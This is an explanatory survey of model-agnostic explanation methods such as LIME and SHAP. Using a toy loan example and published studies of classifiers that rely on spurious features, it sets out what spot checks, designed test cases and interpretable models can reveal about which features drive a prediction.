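# Model-agnostic explanations of individual predictions: what they can and cannot show about which features matter

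## Features, predictions and black-box access

A model-agnostic explanation method is a way to find out which parts of an input a predictive model's output depended on, using only the inputs sent to the model and the outputs it returns. Such methods belong to explainable AI, the field concerned with making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The two most widely used are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features using a rule from game theory.

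Demand for explanations comes mostly from fields where models affect people's lives, such as lending, hiring and medicine. Liao and Varshney (2021) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that the European Union's data protection regulation requires organisations to give people affected by automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can rarely get that information by reading the model itself. A neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for one prediction, and Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, that nobody can follow them from input to output.

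### From features to a decision

A predictive model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns an output f(x). A feature is one piece of the input that the model may use, such as an applicant's income, a word in a film review or a patch of an image. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, work through a typical case using records of 270 patients. Each record has 13 features, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a stress test, and shows whether the patient had heart disease. A learning algorithm searches for a function that fits these records, and that function then makes predictions for patients whose diagnosis is not yet known. Its output can be a category or a probability for each category. Such a probability is one example of a score, a number that the model assigns to the input.

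To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the decision often depends on other quantities too. A lender may combine the estimated probability of default with costs and benefits to get an expected profit, and lend when that profit is high enough, so a fairly risky applicant gets the loan if the interest rate is high. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), who give this example in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining a score and explaining a decision are different tasks, because a feature can change the score a lot without moving it across the threshold. Most applicants want the decision explained. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) remark in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that a loan applicant probably cares less about the exact value of a credit score than about why it is below 700.

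### Black-box access

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs without seeing its internals. Typing prompts into ChatGPT is black-box access, and so is observing the ratings a hiring algorithm gives job applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car; an auditor who also has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can inspect every component as well. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access white-box when it covers all the internals, including the weights, the values that pass through the network as it runs, and its gradients (the slopes of its output). Grey-box access is anything in between.

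The border between black-box and grey-box access is a little blurred for scores. Casper and colleagues count a language model's sampling probabilities as internal information, and so as grey-box, but anyone who can query a credit model whose ordinary output is a score can see that score. Access to the score matters because splitting it into parts requires the score itself, or at least a decision coded as 0 or 1, which is much coarser, whereas searching for a change that flips the decision requires only the yes or no.

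A model-agnostic method needs only black-box access, so it works on any predictive model. According to Molnar, all such methods sample some data, change it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. If a bank replaces its model with one of a different design, the same procedure still runs, provided the inputs and outputs keep their form. Model-specific methods use internals such as gradients or tree structure. For example, one importance measure uses the branching points in a forest of decision trees, so it does not apply to a neural network, which has none.

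A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A credit model may depend mainly on income across all applicants but still refuse one of them because of debt.

Because an analyst can choose the inputs freely, causal questions about the model are unusually easy to settle. To learn whether a higher income would have changed the output, the analyst raises the income and runs the model again. The result may not hold outside the model, since a higher income that lifts an applicant's score may not improve the applicant's real chance of repaying. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, warns that readers of explanations in high-stakes domains often mistake them for causal effects when the methods have measured only associations relative to some reference data.

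### Four meanings of "this feature drove the prediction"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) conclude in *Null importance* that the question "which features matter, and in what sense?" has no single answer. A feature may be associated with the outcome in the data, improve the accuracy of predictions, change the output of a fitted function, or have a causal effect in the world. The fitted function is what matters when explaining a prediction that a given model has already made. Even then, "this feature drove the prediction" can mean at least four things, referred to here as sensitivity, contribution, sufficiency and necessity.

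A toy model from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) shows that they can differ. It has three yes/no features and the score 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃. The decision is positive when the score is at least 0.5. If all three features are 1, the score is 0.6.

Sensitivity means that a small change in the feature changes the score. For a feature that varies continuously, the natural measure is the slope of f at the input, ∂f/∂xⱼ. For yes/no features, the smallest change is a switch from 1 to 0, which lowers the toy score by 0.4 for x₁ and by 0.1 for each of the others. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish three grades of insensitivity: the slope is zero at this input, the feature has no effect anywhere near this input, or it has no effect on f at all. For smooth functions, each grade follows from the next, but not the reverse. A zero slope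 is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant, especially in models built from decision trees, whose scores change in steps and are flat in between. For example, an extra ten dollars of income may leave such a score unchanged even if an extra ten thousand would change it a lot.

A feature contributes to a prediction if it accounts for part of the gap between that prediction and the prediction for a baseline, which is the input or set of inputs that the explained case is compared with. The number each feature receives is its attribution, φⱼ. Many methods aim for a property that *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists as completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the whole gap: φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If f is a weighted sum, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline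 value. With a baseline of all zeros, the toy features get 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If x₁ is 1 in the baseline instead, its attribution drops to 0, although the model and the explained case are the same.

The gap is harder to divide when features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, if the score is x₁ times x₂, both features are 1 and the baseline is all zeros, removing either feature lowers the score from 1 to 0. The two losses add up to 2, but the gap is only 1. Dividing it therefore requires a rule, such as Shapley values.

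Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measures interaction by comparing two effects of the same feature. The in-context effect is the change in output when the feature's value in the explained case is replaced with one from a background record. The standalone effect is the change when the background record takes the explained case's value for that feature and keeps its other values. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, and it is zero whenever the feature enters f as a separate added term. In a medical-insurance model, smoking had a large standalone effect, and its interaction part switched sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single attribution does not show such patterns. Oh also classified features by how they act, such as being amplified or made redundant by other features. Across eight real datasets, between 45 and 57% of feature pairs with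 nearly identical SHAP values fell into different classes.

A feature is sufficient if it fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. No single feature in the toy model is sufficient, since x₁ alone reaches only 0.4, but x₁ and x₂ together are sufficient because they reach 0.5. Strict sufficiency is rare in realistic models, so Watson and colleagues instead use the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution gets the same decision, given that it shares the feature value. If x₂ and x₃ are fair coin tosses, x₁ = 1 is sufficient with probability 3/4. If each of them is 1 in 95% of cases, the probability rises above 99%. The result depends on the choice of distribution, much as contributions depend on the choice of baseline.

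Necessity means that changing the feature, with the others held as they are, would flip the decision. Setting x₁ to 0 drops the toy score to 0.2 and the decision flips. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves 0.5, which still passes, and the same goes for x₃, yet setting both to 0 gives 0.4 and fails. A group of features can thus be necessary when none of its members is. *An Interventional Approach to Real-Time Disaster Assessment via Causal Attribution* (2025) describes a tool built on this meaning: a user clicks on a county and sees the features whose change could alter the model's output for it. (Watson and colleagues use the word differently, for the share of cases with a given decision in which the feature value is present.)

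In the toy case, x₂ has a positive sensitivity and a positive contribution, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. So "x₂ contributed 0.1" does not mean "without x₂ the answer would have been no." Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point about a refused loan for which annual income and loan amount have the two largest weights. The weights do not show whether changing one of the two would have secured the loan, whether both would have had to change, or whether even changing both would not have been enough.

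The main methods correspond fairly well to these meanings. Liao and Varshney match techniques to groups of questions that users ask about AI systems. They draw the questions from a bank of more than 50, which Liao and collaborators compiled from interviews with 20 designers. Four of the groups correspond to the four meanings.

| Meaning | What holds for the explained prediction | User's question | Methods |
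|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A small change in the feature moves the score | What if the input changes? | Single-feature changes; LIME, over a neighbourhood of the input |
| Contribution | The feature accounts for part of the gap from a baseline | Why this prediction? | Shapley values and SHAP; LIME, as people usually read it |
| Sufficiency | The feature fixes the decision | What can change without altering the prediction? | Anchors, short rules that nearly always preserve the decision |
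| Necessity | Changing the feature flips the decision | What would have to change for a different prediction? | Counterfactual explanations, changed inputs that get another decision |

LIME appears twice because it outputs the slopes of a simple model fitted near the input, but most users read those slopes as shares of the prediction. Liao and Varshney list both LIME and anchors under "why".

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that some explanation methods are clearer than others about what they measure. Counterfactuals and anchors each answer a question that an ordinary person could ask. Attribution methods are all supposed to find the important features, but they often give very different results for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formal versions of one idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the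 theory of computation, where several independent definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent. The disagreement also complicates claims about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. A set of attributions can be exactly right about each feature's contribution and still mislead a reader who wanted to know what would change the decision.

### The loan example

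One small case allows all the methods to run on the same numbers. A lender records three yes/no features for each applicant: high income (I), low debt (D) and a favoured postcode (P), each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Four models are available, and every one of them starts from 0.1 + 0.2I. They differ in what they add:

- The debt-only model adds 0.6D.
- The postcode-only model adds 0.6P.
- The both-needed model adds 0.6 if D and P are both 1.
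- The either-enough model adds 0.6 if at least one of D and P is 1.

The lender approves an application when the score is above 0.5. Income always moves the score by 0.2 but never changes a decision, because the score is at most 0.3 without the extra 0.6 and at least 0.7 with it.

Among real applicants, D always equals P. Both are 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the other half. Half of the applicants have a high income, independently of D and P. The eight possible inputs and their scores are as follows.

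| I | D | P | Debt-only | Postcode-only | Both-needed | Either-enough | Share of real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | none |
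| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/4 |

The lender has reason to care which model it is using. Suppose low debt makes people repay, and postcode was only correlated with low debt in the lender's records. Postcode is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the available data but not in the situations where the model will be used. The postcode-only model will start making mistakes when people with heavy debts move into the favoured area.

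The example explains the prediction for an applicant with high income, low debt and a favoured postcode (I = D = P = 1). This applicant scores 0.9 under all four models and gets the loan.

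## What checking individual predictions shows and what it leaves out

The simplest way to check a model is to read a sample of its predictions and judge whether each is right. This is called a spot check, and it needs only black-box access and no explanation method. It is good at finding errors but is much less useful for identifying which features the model used.

### How a spot check works

A lender could draw 100 past applicants at random, run the model on their records, and compare each decision with whether the applicant repaid. Because the draw is random, the lender can generalise from the 100 to everyone else. Picking applicants who had complained would probably turn up more errors per hour of work, but the share of errors among them would not be an estimate of the model's error rate.

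The cases also have to be independent of each other and of the training data. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* (2026) describes a classifier that made no errors on its internal test set. The researchers had removed exact duplicate files but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of one patient's scan may have ended up in both the training and test sets. They treat the perfect score as a reason for caution.

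The next step is to compare the prediction with the correct answer, which the checker often doesn't have. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In medicine, the answer is usually the result of another test. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), labels for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in a tumour, may come from antibody staining, DNA analysis or clinical reports, and two such tests can disagree for biological reasons. A mismatch between prediction and label therefore doesn't always mean the model is wrong.

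Finally, the checker groups the errors, for instance by separating wrongly approved applicants from wrongly refused ones, or by comparing regions and loan sizes. The important figure is the error rate within each group. Six errors among self-employed applicants are a 60% error rate if the sample includes ten such applicants, but only 10% if it includes sixty.

### What it establishes

A spot check mainly gives an estimate of the model's error rate, with a margin of uncertainty. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 100 predictions are correct, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3%. After n cases without an error, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. If 5 of the 100 predictions are wrong, the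 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%.

These figures are averages over the population the lender sampled. If a type of applicant makes up 1% of that population, more than a third of random samples of 100 cases will include no one of that type, so a model that always fails on them can easily pass.

Reading the errors one by one can reveal problems that the error rate doesn't show. The checker may notice that the model fails on people with irregular incomes, or that some records list monthly income and others annual income. Some apparent errors turn out to be mislabelled data, such as a repaid loan that a clerk recorded as a default. These findings are often more useful than the error rate because someone can fix the problems.

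### Models that agree on every real case

None of this shows which features the model used. In the loan example, all four models give each real applicant the same score. Suppose the lender initially thinks each model is equally likely to be the one in use. Each real applicant's score is equally probable under all four, so each model's probability stays at 1/4, even after a million applicants. Grouping the errors doesn't help either, since the four models make the same errors about the same people.

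No analysis of the same cases can solve this problem. The debt-only model and the postcode-only model produce matching scores for every real applicant, so any procedure that uses only those applicants and their scores must give the same answer about whether each model uses postcode, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

The difference between these models has no effect as long as low debt and a favoured postcode always go together. If heavily indebted people in the favoured area start to apply, the postcode-only and either-enough models will approve them, while the debt-only and both-needed models will refuse them.

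Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, so real cases can distinguish the models, though not very efficiently. If debt and postcode pointed to different predictions for 1% of applicants, the debt-only and postcode-only models would still agree on the other 99%. A random sample of 100 would contain about one applicant on whom the models disagreed, and averaging over the sample would hide that disagreement. The lender would do better to examine the 1% separately.

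Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, did much the same with models that infer a tumour's molecular traits from pictures of its tissue. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability, so a model can score well on BRAF by recognising the instability. The sample included more than 8,000 patients with four types of cancer, according to the University of Warwick's press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models within subgroups, such as only tumours with the instability. For some tasks the models reached just over 80% overall, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess. A fall within subgroups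 shows that the overall figure depended a good deal on other traits, though it doesn't prove that a model ignores the BRAF mutation entirely.

### Correct predictions that rest on spurious features

A spot check counts a correct prediction as a success regardless of which features the model used to make it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a well-known example of how misleading this can be in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. To estimate how it would do outside that collection, they tested it on 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

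They also trained a cleaned version after removing many features that were unlikely to generalise. It was less accurate than the original on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have favoured the version that generalised worse.

Much of the trouble came from the posts' headers. The 2016 blog post *LIME* examines another post from the newsgroup data, which a similar classifier labelled correctly because of words in its header. The word "Posting" appeared in 21.6% of the training examples, and only two of those were about Christianity. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so relying on it did not lower a classifier's test score.

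Spurious features may not account for the whole drop, because web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in style, and even the cleaned version lost almost 20 points. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence, because the material changed in the same way for both. Reading more of the errors might not have revealed the problem. In an earlier experiment cited by Ribeiro and colleagues, people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data and still did not notice it.

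Researchers call models like this Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The best-known case in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. They were almost level on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model. But the older model relied mainly on a source tag, which is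 text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photos.

The researchers found this with heatmaps computed from the models' internals, a model-specific method. They then confirmed it by altering the images. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's "horse" prediction considerably but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari switched the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

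The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square, which on aeroplane photos was mostly plain blue. They missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only after a program had grouped the heatmaps by similarity. So reading individual explanations has some of the same limits as reading individual predictions.

Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade, and Lapuschkin and colleagues take this as clear evidence that analysing a model from observations "does not work". That goes a bit far, because the Ferrari test also relies on observing the model's output, though on an image made for the purpose.

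Both classifiers are old, but much larger models can have the same problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that even foundation models, with billions of parameters and vast, varied training datasets, can pick up features unrelated to the task.

### Errors with several possible causes: huskies and wolves

An error reveals more than a correct prediction, but it usually has several possible causes. If a loan model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, it may have relied on postcode, given too much weight to debt, or assigned a sensible probability to someone who was an exception.

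Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well people can work out what a classifier relies on from its individual predictions alone. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

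The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions, of which eight were correct and two were mistakes, on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches of each image that contributed most to the prediction, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority vote whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

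| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

So at least 13 students named snow only in the second round. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the explanations, because the experiment had no control group that looked at the photos twice without them. People may look harder at the backgrounds just because they are asked the same question again. The task was also easy for an explanation method, with a single visible cue that has a simple name.

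In the first round, twelve students guessed from the raw cases that the classifier was using snow. They had a chance to do so because the ten photos included two that it got wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without it. In the other eight, snow and species went together, as debt and postcode do among real applicants. If all ten had been like that, the predictions would have fitted a good wolf detector equally well. Even with the two mistakes, all the students also suggested other patterns before they saw the explanations, so the twelve suspected snow but could not be sure of it.

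### Designed test cases

A tester who can make a husky-on-snow case on purpose doesn't have to wait for one to turn up. In the loan example, two invented applicants with high incomes are enough:

| Model | Low debt, other postcode | High debt, favoured postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-only | Approved | Refused |
| Postcode-only | Refused | Approved |
| Both-needed | Refused | Refused |
| Either-enough | Approved | Approved |

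Each model gives a different pair of answers, so two decisions are enough to show which model is in use, which a million real applicants could not reveal. The lender can do this without seeing the scores.

With images, researchers usually break a correlation by covering part of the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained neural networks to detect five conditions on chest X-rays and then tested them on X-rays with parts blacked out. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For all five conditions, the models trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. In the second case, the AUC was near or below 0.5 for three of the conditions, including pneumonia.

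Part of this may have a legitimate explanation, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can be visible outside them. That explanation is weak for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lung tissue. Blacked-out images also look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can lower a score. Masking gave a more reassuring result when the same team tested glaucoma diagnosis from eye photos. Models given only the optic disc scored 0.78, compared with 0.58 for models given everything except the disc. This is roughly what one would hope for, because doctors diagnose glaucoma from the disc.

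A dataset can contain a spurious feature that a given model doesn't use. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on only the silent parts of recordings from five clinical speech datasets. For TORGO, a dataset on dysarthria (a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control), one set of sound features gave an F1 score of 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on full recordings. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. With the same features, silence did clearly worse than full recordings on a smartphone dataset for Parkinson's disease, at 0.59 against 0.74. TORGO also has only 15 speakers, so the test set held about three. Even a solid result of this kind would show only that the silence contains clues to the diagnosis, not whether a classifier trained on full recordings relies on them.

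To find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, the tester has to keep the trained model fixed and change its inputs. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports such a test on models whose training data paired a target sound with a particular background, such as birds with wind. Removing the background significantly lowered performance for four of the five pairs. For the fifth, dogs with clocks, there was no evidence that the model depended on the background. A spurious correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but does not prove that it does.

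Designed tests can also use real cases, if every combination of the features occurs somewhere. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that diagnose peripheral artery disease from images made with light pulses and ultrasound. The images came from two devices of the same type, each of which left distinct traces of noise. One classifier was trained on data in which device and disease were correlated, and another on data in which they were not. The researchers varied the correlation between device and disease in the test set. The first classifier scored well when the correlation was as strong as in training or stronger, but its score fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. The second classifier's score stayed stable. A random test set from the same source as the training data would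 have had the same correlation, so the biased classifier would have scored well on it.

Designed cases do not replace sampled ones, though, because their artificial mix gives no estimate of the error rate in ordinary use. They also require changing one feature while leaving the rest alone, which is simple in a table of applicants but difficult in an X-ray. And unless there are few enough inputs to try them all, the tester has to suspect something first. Three yes/no features give only eight possible inputs, but 30 give more than a billion. The test of pasting a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, for example, came only after a heatmap had highlighted the corner of a horse photo.

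## The case for methods that work on any model, and the case against

A designed test needs a suspected feature to check, and an explanation method can suggest one. The lender could explain its current model from the outside, using a method that works on any model, or it could switch to a model simple enough for a person to read. Researchers have argued for a decade about which is better. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of data and on who wants the explanation.

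### The argument for keeping explanation and model apart

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for explaining models without examining their internal workings. The prevailing approach at the time was to use an interpretable model, whose parts a person can inspect and understand, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features.

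LIME explains a single prediction by changing the model's inputs and training a readable model to imitate how the output changes. Both techniques are older. Craven and Shavlik (1996) trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) changed a model's inputs and used game theory to turn the resulting changes in output into explanations.

Supporters of model-agnostic methods say their biggest advantage is that developers can choose any model. Sentiment analysis, for example, means judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The vocabulary is so large that a short list of rules is unlikely to be accurate, and words such as "not" change the meaning of the words around them. A developer who insists on a readable model for this task has to accept worse predictions.

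The explanation can also take whatever form the reader needs. One reader may want only the evidence for a prediction, a developer looking for bugs will also want the evidence against it, and a rejected applicant will want to know what would have changed the decision. Readers also differ in how much detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were too many and another in which a user analysed 29,050. An interpretable model mostly fixes the form and level of detail in advance, since a rule list, for example, can be explained only through its rules.

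A model-agnostic method can explain a prediction in different units from those the model uses. Many text models convert words into embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so even a simple model trained on them is as hard to read as a complex one. A model-agnostic method can delete words from the sentence and measure how each one affects the prediction, however the model represents them. For images, it can use patches instead of pixels.

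Finally, model-agnostic methods are practical for anyone who has more than one model. If the lender replaces its model, its staff don't have to learn to read a new kind of explanation. To compare the old model with a candidate, the lender can put two explanations of the same type side by side, which is easier than comparing a list of rules with a table of weights.

### "This is not bad."

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the last two points with the sentence "This is not bad." and two sentiment classifiers. One was a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, and it used sentence embeddings. They explained both with LIME, and each explanation was a bar chart with one weight per word.

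For the LSTM's positive prediction, LIME gave positive weights to "not" and even to "bad". The prediction depended on the two words together, so removing either one removed the reason for it. LIME's weighted sum has no term for a combination, so it splits the effect between the two words.

The example shows that one format can describe very different models, but also that it can hide how they differ. A logistic regression adds up one weight per word, so its bar chart comes close to describing the model. The LSTM's chart reduces an interaction between two words to two separate numbers. A reader who sees only the charts can't tell that the LSTM needs both words, because two positive weights could equally come from a model for which either word alone was enough. The both-needed and either-enough loan models likewise differ only in how debt and postcode combine.

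Ribeiro and colleagues concede several difficulties. A very complex model may be hard to understand as a whole even if each prediction has a clear explanation. Explanations of different predictions can appear to contradict each other because features interact. For example, "bad" counts in favour of this sentence but would count against most others. In some settings the law or ethics may demand an exact explanation, and a black box may then be unacceptable. People can also act more easily on what they learn from a model with visible parts, for example by correcting one of those parts. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that a readable model may be the better choice if it is just as accurate.

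### Rudin's objection

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people, rather than add explanations to black boxes (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). The main point of dispute with Rudin is how often an interpretable model is just as accurate as a black box.

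Part of the argument is logical. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and the lender could use it instead of the original. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the reader usually doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can agree with the model on every real applicant and still use the wrong feature. Suppose the lender uses the postcode-only model and a consultant explains it with the debt-only formula. The formula gives the right scores, but it attributes them to debt instead of postcode. Rudin describes a similar case involving COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race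 had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, the linear model described a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS computes them.

The logical argument is sound for explanations that imitate the model, but some explanations don't imitate it. "With high debt, this applicant would have been refused" is a claim about one altered input. The lender can run the model to check whether the claim is exactly true, though it leaves out nearly everything else about how the model behaves. *Methods Overview* similarly distinguishes counterfactuals and plots of single-feature changes, which reflect the model's raw predictions, from LIME and SHAP, which are themselves a kind of model on top of the model.

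Rudin also objects that explanations can be incomplete. In one example, two heatmaps for the same photo of a Siberian husky look almost the same, although one shows the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps show which part of the image the network used but not how. Rudin grants, however, that explanations can catch some errors. She writes that either an explainable or an interpretable model would have revealed that one neural network was picking up the word "portable" in chest X-rays.

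Rudin also argues that for tabular data with meaningful columns, there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on that data.

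Rudin explains such results by arguing that a finite dataset often allows many models with nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. The four loan models are a small example, since they are equally accurate on real applicants and two of them are plain sums. An algorithm may still find a bad readable model, because the postcode-only model is as simple as the debt-only model. But a lender who can read the formula will see P in it without having to invent any applicants.

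### How much accuracy a readable model costs

*Stop Explaining* compared readable models mostly with the black boxes of its time. On tabular data, the strongest of these were usually boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Tabular foundation models have since emerged as a rival. These are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. They take a whole training table as input and predict new rows without further training.

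Readable models have improved as well. The usual contender is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which has the form

g(prediction) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here β is a constant, g is a fixed conversion such as the one between probabilities and log-odds, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for one selected pair of features. A person can plot every curve and surface to see exactly what the model does. One pair term for debt and postcode is enough to represent all four loan models. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features.

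The broadest comparison comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It rates models by Elo, the system used for chess players, with a default random forest (an average of many decision trees) fixed at 1,000 points. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win about 91% of their comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the results below, which are from November 2026. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset is than that of the model in that row, as a percentage averaged across datasets.

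| Model | Type | Elo, all datasets | Elo, predicting numbers | Elo, predicting categories | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,521 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Interpretable | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | Interpretable | 988 | 435 | 1,070 | 33.8% |

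By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM about 70% of the time, and Kumo-Tabular about 98%. A win can be narrow, so the last column matters more to a lender. For a yes/no task where the error is 1 minus the AUC, cutting the error by 20% would raise the AUC from 0.90 to 0.92. The EBM is much closer to boosted trees when predicting categories than when predicting numbers. This EBM entry also combines several fitted EBMs, so it is harder to interpret than a single one.

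Other comparisons vary with the data. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. The foundation model TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, ahead of an EBM at 2.26 and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, at 3.30. The small size of these datasets may help explain why the EBM did better there than on TabArena. On 49 classification datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828.

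Choosing a readable model also takes some work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best at predicting a number. When the task was to predict one of two categories, as in lending, no ranking of the methods held from one dataset to the next. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train.

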